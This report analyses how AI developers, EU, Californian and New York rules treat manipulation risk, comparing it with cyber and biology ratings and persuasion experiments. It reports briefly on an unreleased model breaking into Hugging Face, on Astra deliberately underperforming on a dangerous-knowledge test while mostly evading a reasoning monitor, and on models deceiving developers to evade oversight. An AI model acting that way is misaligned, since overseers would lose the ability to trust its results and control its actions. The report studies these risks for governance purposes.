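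xAI's response to the biology results was more concrete. After Grok 4.20 matched or beat the human baselines on tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, the company pointed to filters that block requests for restricted biological and chemical information. It describes no safeguard specifically for manipulation. It does train its models to be less deceptive and less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear, but it treats those as part of loss of control.

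### Anthropic, Meta and Amazon

Anthropic divides its commitments between two documents. One is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025 to meet California's new AI law and other regulations, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. The framework covers harmful manipulation as well as cyber, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic says the framework describes how the company assesses and mitigates these risks, with a tiered system for evaluating models against them.

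Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company thinks good practice should be, even where the law doesn't require it. In describing the two documents, Anthropic mentions manipulation only in connection with the compliance framework. The GovAI review of Google DeepMind's framework describes this kind of split as unnecessary. One disadvantage is that readers have to compare two documents to find out whether a developer tracks a risk because it believes the risk is severe or because a regulator asked it to.

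METR counts Meta and Amazon among twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by late 2025. Neither included persuasion in its 2025 framework. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, while Amazon's covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Either company may have expanded its framework since then.

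### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. The laboratory then applied it to recent models from several developers in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas, including persuasion and manipulation, cyber offence, and biological and chemical risks. For each, the researchers consider where a model would operate, who or what might cause the harm, and which capabilities would make it possible.

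They place models in three zones. A model in the green zone can be deployed routinely with monitoring. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. Crossing a "red line" means the risk is intolerable, and the developer should suspend development or deployment.

In July 2025, the researchers found no model in the red zone. Their results for the three risks were:

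- **Persuasion and manipulation:** most models were in the yellow zone, because they were effective at influencing people.
- **Cyber offence:** no model had crossed the yellow line.
- **Biological and chemical risks:** the researchers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed threat modelling.

This closely resembles OpenAI's first scorecard for GPT-4o, with persuasion in the middle of the scale and cyber at the bottom. It is useful evidence that OpenAI's ratings didn't depend only on its own tests. But as with OpenAI's labels, a yellow rating needn't mean the same amount of harm in each area. The cyber result is also out of date, since OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyber in September 2026.

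The laboratory and Google DeepMind reached quite different conclusions about persuasion within four months of each other. Both found that models could influence people, but the laboratory treated this as enough for an early warning, while Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro wasn't near the company's alert threshold. They seem to disagree mostly about how much influence is dangerous, and neither has published strong evidence connecting its threshold to a particular amount of harm.

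The table compares the developers' published positions. For Meta and Amazon, it refers to their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Is persuasion named? | Is there a threshold? | Is it tested? | Does it trigger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Yes, one exploratory CCL | Yes, in studies with people | Yes, at the CCL |
| Microsoft | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No, still under research | Methods still under research | Not at a set level, but a usage ban applies |
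| xAI | Yes, as harmful manipulation | None stated | Yes, in a game between two models | No specific trigger stated |
| Anthropic | Yes, as harmful manipulation, in its compliance framework | Describes a tiered system for its listed risks | Says that it assesses the risk | Says that it mitigates the risk |
| Meta | No | No | Not required | No |
| Amazon | No | No | Not required | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, as persuasion and manipulation | Yes, a yellow line and a red line | Yes, on several developers' models | Recommends stronger mitigations at yellow and suspension at red |

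## What do laws and codes require, and how has OpenAI responded?

Three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the European Union published a code of practice that lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks an advanced AI developer must always assess. California and New York have since adopted laws on catastrophic AI risk that barely address persuasion. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, to satisfy both the European and Californian rules.

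### The EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to meet those duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the chairs of the groups that drafted it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) confirms that the company contributed to the code and endorsed it.

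The code's safety chapter names four "specified systemic risks": CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must look for other risks too and can decide that a model doesn't pose them, but they can't decide this about the four. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter the same way.

Manipulation fits on this list partly because the AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if those effects can spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A stolen election in which nobody died could therefore qualify, though it probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm.

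The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so the definition covers both a campaign aimed at millions of voters and a chatbot that misleads one defence minister. It gives particular weight to conversations over several turns and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. The word "distortion" suggests that honest argument doesn't count, but the code includes no test for distinguishing honest argument from distortion.

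### What the code requires for each risk

Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the code has to work through several steps for each of the four risks:

- describe scenarios in which the harm could happen
- test the model with evaluations that are at least state of the art
- estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
- decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail
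- if the risk isn't acceptable, restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

To decide what is acceptable, the developer must define "systemic risk tiers", the code's version of capability thresholds. Each tier must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

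The code allows developers to use other criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, but not for any of the four risks, which include manipulation.

Some of these demands are modest. A developer needs to define only one risk tier that its model has not reached, and it can estimate harm with a single word such as "moderate". The standards for testing are much stricter. Results must be reproducible and hold outside the test, and testers must try at least as hard as a likely attacker would to draw out the model's abilities. Outside evaluators must usually test the model as well. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing most risks.

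Developers would struggle to meet these standards with the manipulation tests they have published so far. Some of the tests involve no people, and results from one country may not hold in another. A developer could quickly define a tier for manipulation, but would find it much harder to show that a model is below it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the act mainly requires developers to publish a framework for managing risk, disclose how they define and assess catastrophic risk thresholds, and report certain safety incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state's final amendments aligned some of the act's key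 definitions with California's.

The two laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, and the first of the definition's two parts sets the scale of harm. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's original bill used the term "critical harm" instead and required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

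The second part limits what the model must have done. It has to do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

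Persuasion isn't on the list, so if a foreign government used a model to swing an election, the model's conduct would fall outside the definition, no matter how many people it persuaded and even if the result led to deadly riots.

The closest match is "theft by false pretense", or obtaining property by lying. Suppose a model acting on its own sold shares in a fake investment fund and took $10,000 from each victim. It would need more than 100,000 victims to pass $1 billion, and a court would have to treat all the thefts as one incident. If a fraudster supervised the model throughout, the same losses wouldn't count.

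Persuasion could also matter as a step towards something on the list, such as a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The laws would then apply because of the attack or escape, and a developer could comply without measuring how persuasive its model was.

New York's law addresses deception aimed at the developer more directly. A "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. No equivalent rule covers a model that deceives the public.

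California's legislators narrowed their bill before it passed, merging a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law therefore gives developers little reason to set a threshold for persuasion unless they think persuasion could lead to one of the listed catastrophes.

| | EU code | California | New York |
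|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet the AI Act's duties | Law since January 2026 | Law from January 2027 |
| Minimum harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Same as California |
| Is manipulation named? | Yes | No | No |
| Could an election campaign count? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the developer set thresholds for manipulation? | Yes, at least one measurable tier | No | No |

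### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI uses one document for both sets of rules. It serves as the framework that Californian law requires and as the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU duties. OpenAI almost certainly included manipulation because of the EU code, since Californian law doesn't require it and the company had removed persuasion from its own framework a year earlier.

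OpenAI's definitions of cyber and CBRN risk follow the code nearly word for word, but its definition of manipulation leaves out the code's references to beliefs, high-stakes decision-makers and personalised targeting. Its examples of manipulation are all coordinated campaigns. A model that misled one defence minister would clearly fall under the code's definition but might not under OpenAI's.

The framework sets three tiers for each of the other risks. The table paraphrases them.

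| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Matches public resources, or gives material help with known methods of attack | Removes the bottlenecks that stop small groups from scaling up attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| CBRN | Offers little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
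| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks at below expert level, and deceives only when heavily prompted | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

For cyber and CBRN, the second and third tiers closely resemble the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The loss-of-control tiers include deception, but only of the people and systems that oversee the model. Like New York's lawmakers, OpenAI set no standard for models that deceive people other than their developer.

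OpenAI provides only a short paragraph on manipulation where it should provide risk tiers. It calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is so new, and says "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it hasn't described any tier. Google DeepMind used similar language about its manipulation threshold but still published the threshold.

OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. In its section on risk analysis, it writes that "many" manipulation risks "are best addressed" this way, and gives influence operations as the example. In its section on tiers, it writes that the risks in general "may be" best addressed this way. The first claim is easier to defend because it allows for risks that monitoring would miss.

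The framework doesn't specify what this monitoring would look for, how quickly staff would act, or what finding would make OpenAI withdraw a model. OpenAI can be specific about monitoring when it treats a risk as urgent. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company introduced monitoring that samples every token (a small piece of text that a model processes). Constantin reported that the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, adds about 20% to computing costs, and is compulsory for certain training runs. A comparable commitment on manipulation would make OpenAI's preference for monitoring much more convincing.

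### How it relates to the Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties. This works for cyber and biology, where OpenAI already had thresholds to adapt. It had none for manipulation, which may be the simplest explanation for the missing tiers.

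OpenAI presents the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond legal requirements. But the compliance document has the wider scope on manipulation, since the Preparedness Framework has no category for it.

OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its most important release decisions, and in September 2026 it applied its Critical threshold to Astra. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also may not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which in principle includes risk from manipulation. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each risk, so it has no published standard to apply to manipulation.

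### Do the missing tiers satisfy the code?

OpenAI's framework, as published, doesn't appear to satisfy the code. The code requires at least one measurable tier for manipulation, and OpenAI gives none. The code also requires an estimate of probability and severity for every identified risk, but OpenAI writes that it currently makes these estimates for the other three risks. Monitoring after release isn't enough, because the code also requires an assessment beforehand.

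OpenAI's public document is only a summary. Under the code, the AI Office gets the full framework without redactions, and the public version can leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. But the full version seems unlikely to contain tiers for manipulation, since OpenAI published its tiers for biological weapons, which are surely at least as sensitive, and describes its work on assessing manipulation as being in the "early stages".

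The field's newness isn't a strong defence either. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, yet it published three of those. The code's opening principles call for precaution where a lack of scientific data prevents a complete assessment, which would favour a provisional tier over none.

OpenAI has a better argument under another of those principles, which credits developers who can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means. It could argue that investigators who catch real influence operations do more good than a threshold based on poor tests. This argument has some merit, because a tier with no established link to harm might satisfy the wording of the code while giving false reassurance. But OpenAI would have to demonstrate that monitoring works at least as well, and the framework contains no such evidence.

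The code also lets developers reduce some of their duties, for example by skipping outside evaluations, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use this rule for manipulation, OpenAI would need suitable benchmarks on which the new model scored no higher than the old one, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. Even then, it would have to define a tier.

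None of this proves that OpenAI has broken the AI Act, because following the code is only one way to comply with it. The AI Office doesn't appear to have publicly judged OpenAI's framework. The office's view matters most because it can read the full version.

OpenAI may have to address the question itself. It promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months from the dates when the Californian law and the EU code took effect. If an assessment finds that it isn't following the code, OpenAI has committed to drafting a plan to fix the problem and updating the framework as appropriate. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for following the code in Europe, oversees this work.

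## How do persuasion, cyber and biological capabilities compare in 2026?

Since OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, its highest cyber rating has risen from below High to Critical, and its biology rating has reached High and stayed there. Outside researchers have since tested persuasion more thoroughly than OpenAI did when it tracked the category.

### OpenAI's ratings since April 2025

ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came out on 17 July, three months after the company dropped persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. OpenAI chose the High rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

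OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity the following February, when its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated a programming model as High because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that by July, all three models in a new family were High in both areas. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave OpenAI's first Critical rating in any category.

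| Model | Card published | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High | Not rated |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | High | High, as a precaution | Not rated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | High | High | Not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | High | Critical | Not rated |

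The order has reversed since 2024, when persuasion was the first category to reach Medium and cybersecurity was the last. Cybersecurity reached Critical seven months after its first High rating.

The main difference between GPT-5.6 and Astra was that only Astra could finish an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find security flaws and build parts of exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), but they couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. Experts supervised the test for safety but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working exploit. The experts then realised this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after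 another 12 hours. It also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Astra didn't show a comparable advance in biology. It scored below the indicative thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biological capability.

### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on persuasion comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The experiments used six models from four companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

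In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated the position again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The models were instructed to persuade by providing information. This strategy had worked best in an earlier UK AI Security Institute project that tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people.

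The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders. To find naturally persuasive people, they ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics for every group, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 top prize. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

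| Human persuaders | Number | Average change they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion-level debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average, more than any human group did. No individual worker or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

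After coaching, the debaters' average effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them how the researchers had instructed the AI, how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

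Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of factual claims a persuader made, true or false, predicted persuasiveness very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

So the models were probably no better than a good debater at choosing each sentence. They won by writing much more in the same time. An AI would lose much of that advantage in a spoken conversation, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than a person's in OpenAI's 2024 study.

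The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3p more after talking to the AI. This is good evidence that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, though people may be much harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

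### Elections and earlier studies

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. They ran these experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They found that the conversations had larger effects on candidate preference than traditional video advertisements typically have.

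The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website. Lin and colleagues ran a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics.

The comparison with advertisements is a little unfair, because a campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who never agreed to discuss politics. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it's unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign. Knowing this may have made some people more guarded and others more willing to listen.

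Unlike the debating experiments, an earlier review found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. The average gap was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour.

Differences in the models and message formats tested help reconcile the two results. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the oldest was GPT-3. Seven of their 12 comparisons used a single fixed message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. A short fixed message prevents an AI from using its speed. When Hackenburg and colleagues removed that speed advantage, they also found a tie between AI and humans,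 and their human opponents were stronger.

The review offers some direct support for this explanation. After accounting for the model and the topic, Hölbling and colleagues estimated that results favoured AI by about half a standard deviation more in conversations than in single messages. But they based this estimate on only 12 results and warned that the calculation might overfit to chance patterns in the data. By the same calculation, GPT-3-generation models were more persuasive than GPT-4-generation models, which is hard to believe.

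The evidence indicates that recent models persuade better than skilled people do in text conversations that the participant has agreed to have. The evidence is much weaker for articles, posts and speech.

### Why haven't these effects appeared at scale?

There is little public evidence that AI has shifted a whole country's opinion by close to 13 points or decided an election, and these experiments could not have shown either. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

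Getting voters' attention is probably the biggest obstacle. The participants were paid, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot without being paid. If a campaign contacted ten million voters, one in a hundred agreed to talk, and each of those moved by 12.9 points, the average change across all ten million would be only 0.13 points. The response rate is invented, but even a rate ten times higher would give an average of about 1.3 points.

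A persuasion campaign is limited by how many people it can reach. It needs access to their phones or social media feeds, and platforms can demand proof of identity or block accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content usually varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. A campaign might therefore gain more from a larger audience than from a better model.

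The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the donation participants received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

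AI's remaining 1.9 points are still notable. In OpenAI's 2024 study, people who talked to GPT-4o by voice kept about a seventh of the effect after one week. In the new experiments, people also kept about a seventh, but for most of a year. The two studies measured different opinions, so the comparison doesn't prove that text conversations have more lasting effects, but it makes it harder to dismiss the results as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

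The role of trust is less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. People may not mind that an argument comes from a machine, but they may discount it if they think the machine is biased towards the other side. This would be a bigger problem for a campaign's openly partisan chatbot than for a general-purpose assistant.

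These obstacles apply mainly to a campaign that has to find an audience. The developer of a popular chatbot already has one, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a chatbot consistently favoured one side, it could reach the same people many times without having to attract them. None of the 2026 experiments tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, and this is probably the most important gap in the evidence.

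A modest national effect would also be hard to detect. Opinion changes for many reasons, rival campaigns may use AI against each other, and there is no version of the same country without AI to compare with. The lack of visible effects is decent evidence against huge effects, but weak evidence against a change of one or two percentage points.

### Rating 2026 models on the 2023 scale

The table applies OpenAI's persuasion levels from December 2023 to the new evidence.

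| Level in 2023 | What the new evidence shows | Have models reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low: a low-quality article | AI persuades better than ordinary people and trained debaters in text conversation | Yes, and they have passed it |
| Medium: typical human writing, or a conversation with a typical person | AI moved opinion by about 13 points and randomly recruited people by 4.7 | Yes, clearly |
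| High: a "country-wide change agent" | AI beat champion-level debaters and professional canvassers, but nobody measured an effect on a country | Yes by OpenAI's working standard, unknown by the written definition |
| Critical: convincing almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | Just over half of opponents did not end up supporting the AI's position, and the only action tested was a small donation | No sign of it |

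OpenAI's low and medium levels are easy to assess. The comparison with randomly recruited people almost exactly fits OpenAI's phrase "a conversation with a typical person", and the AI's effect was more than two and a half times as large as theirs. Older studies of fixed messages found AI about as persuasive as human writers, which also meets the definition of medium.

Whether a model counts as High for persuasion depends on which version of the standard one uses. In December 2024, OpenAI kept o1 below High because it did not outperform "top human writers". Champion debaters with weeks of notice, paid research and cash prizes are a reasonable substitute for those writers, so by that standard the models in these experiments were High for text conversation.

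This rating is open to fair objections. Debaters usually speak to judges in a hall, so they may not be the best at changing one stranger's mind by text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. The new experiments also don't show how a 2026 model would score on the Reddit comparison OpenAI relied on for its own ratings.

The AI's dependence on speed is a weaker objection, because OpenAI's 2023 definition was about making persuasion cheap and plentiful, not eloquent. The researchers paid canvassers at a rate of about £23 per ten minutes. An AI that replies in under a second, to any number of people at once, fits OpenAI's definition well.

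Whether these models meet the written definition of High, which requires matching a country-wide change agent, remains unresolved. They were tested in single conversations with strangers, and no experiment of this kind could establish that.

Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, a High rating after mitigations would have blocked a model's release. The experiments don't settle whether OpenAI's models would have received that rating. The main results combine models from several companies, and they don't show how often OpenAI's safeguards would stop someone from using its models this way. The experiments also didn't include GPT-6 Astra. A much more capable model would probably be at least as persuasive, but GPT-4.5 showed that persuasion and other skills don't always improve together.

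The **Critical** level looks a long way off. An AI that could convince almost anyone would not leave 52% of its opponents unconvinced, even after a short conversation. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity is also very different from acting against one's own interests. But researchers can't ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves, so they may never be able to test this level directly. The best evidence would come from milder experiments and cases in which models had already harmed people.

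### How good is the evidence in each area?

A capability test can be weak evidence of risk because what it measures is very different from the harmful act, or because that act is a long way from causing severe harm. Cyber, biology and persuasion differ a lot in both respects.

**Cyber** tests come closest to observing the harmful act, because testers can check whether an exploit works. Astra's exploits worked against real software with previously unknown flaws. A criminal would take the same steps, but with a different target and purpose.

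Some cyber results are less impressive than they look. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

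Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. There is little doubt that Astra is dangerous, but whether it is Critical depends on what counts as "hardened" and "many" in OpenAI's threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

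**Biology** tests are much less direct. OpenAI's tests for High mostly ask a model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The table shows Astra's scores. OpenAI calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that safety training doesn't hide what the model knows.

| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
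| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold. But Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct answers, and it might have got some of those questions wrong if it had answered. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful, and says laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion. Rating Astra High is a sensible precaution, but the tests haven't shown that it can help a novice make a weapon.

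The tests for the Critical level measure the danger even less directly. In one, a model predicts how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Another concerns mutations in a well-studied human protein. OpenAI says thresholds for most of these tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's low scores are somewhat reassuring, but a model that does badly at these tasks might still help an expert in ways the tests don't cover.

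**Persuasion** evidence has the opposite weakness. In the 2026 experiments, real people changed their minds and gave away money, so the experiments measured persuasion itself. They are much better than the tests in OpenAI's later scorecards, where people graded replies or models played games against each other. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a UK AI Security Institute researcher argues that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that the effect of those arguments depends on the reader and what they already think. The institute's influence team therefore prefers randomised trials.

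It is possible to be confident that models are very persuasive and still be unsure whether that makes them dangerous. It is easy to see how releasing a dangerous pathogen could kill thousands of people. But when a conversation moves a stranger's view of a policy by 13 points, most of the change disappears within a year, and it is unclear how many such conversations would lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people does not answer that question.

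A model can also distort the evidence by underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When also told to avoid detection, Astra gave deliberate wrong answers that a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the time. Astra was following instructions, but the result makes low scores less reassuring in all three areas. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

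Persuasion tests are also by far the slowest. Astra broke into the browser in 41 hours, but the persuasion experiments took seven months, and the researchers then waited months more to see which effects lasted. They contacted the participants again in September 2026, when OpenAI was releasing Astra, which none of the participants had talked to.

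## Should persuasion be governed by usage policies or by capability thresholds?

OpenAI now leaves persuasion to its usage policies. One of several reasons for this approach is that a developer can rewrite its usage policies in a day, while good persuasion tests take months.

A developer can have both a usage policy and a capability threshold, as OpenAI did for persuasion until it removed the threshold in April 2025. Critics of the removal want OpenAI to keep banning propagandists, but also to measure how persuasive each new model is and to commit in advance to extra safeguards or a delay if a model reaches a stated level.

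### The case for usage policies

People use chatbots for ordinary persuasive writing such as job applications, fundraising letters and sales pitches, and a model that did this badly would be less useful to almost everyone. Persuasion can also do good directly. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. Training a model not to explain how to make a nerve agent hardly affects most customers, but removing its ability to argue well would make it worse at many other things. A usage policy can allow job applications and forbid fake testimonials, even though both take the same skill.

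Hacking skills have legitimate uses, as persuasion does, but OpenAI still sets capability thresholds for them. It accommodates the legitimate uses partly by giving verified defenders special access. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), for example, describes offering such access to makers of voting systems. This would be hard to copy for persuasion, because a company can check that someone makes voting machines, but nearly everyone has a legitimate reason to be persuasive. A persuasion threshold would probably have to trigger closer monitoring instead of restricted access.

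The harm from persuasion also depends heavily on who delivers the message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example from accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets weren't identical, so this was not a controlled comparison, but their wording is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large. The argument is weaker for a popular chatbot, which already has an audience.

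It is also unclear where to set a threshold for persuasion. The anonymous researcher who defended OpenAI's decision to Goldman and Kahn thought persuasion was a more amorphous risk than weapons or hacking. An exploit either works or it doesn't, but nothing obvious changes when a model shifts opinions by 14 points instead of 12.

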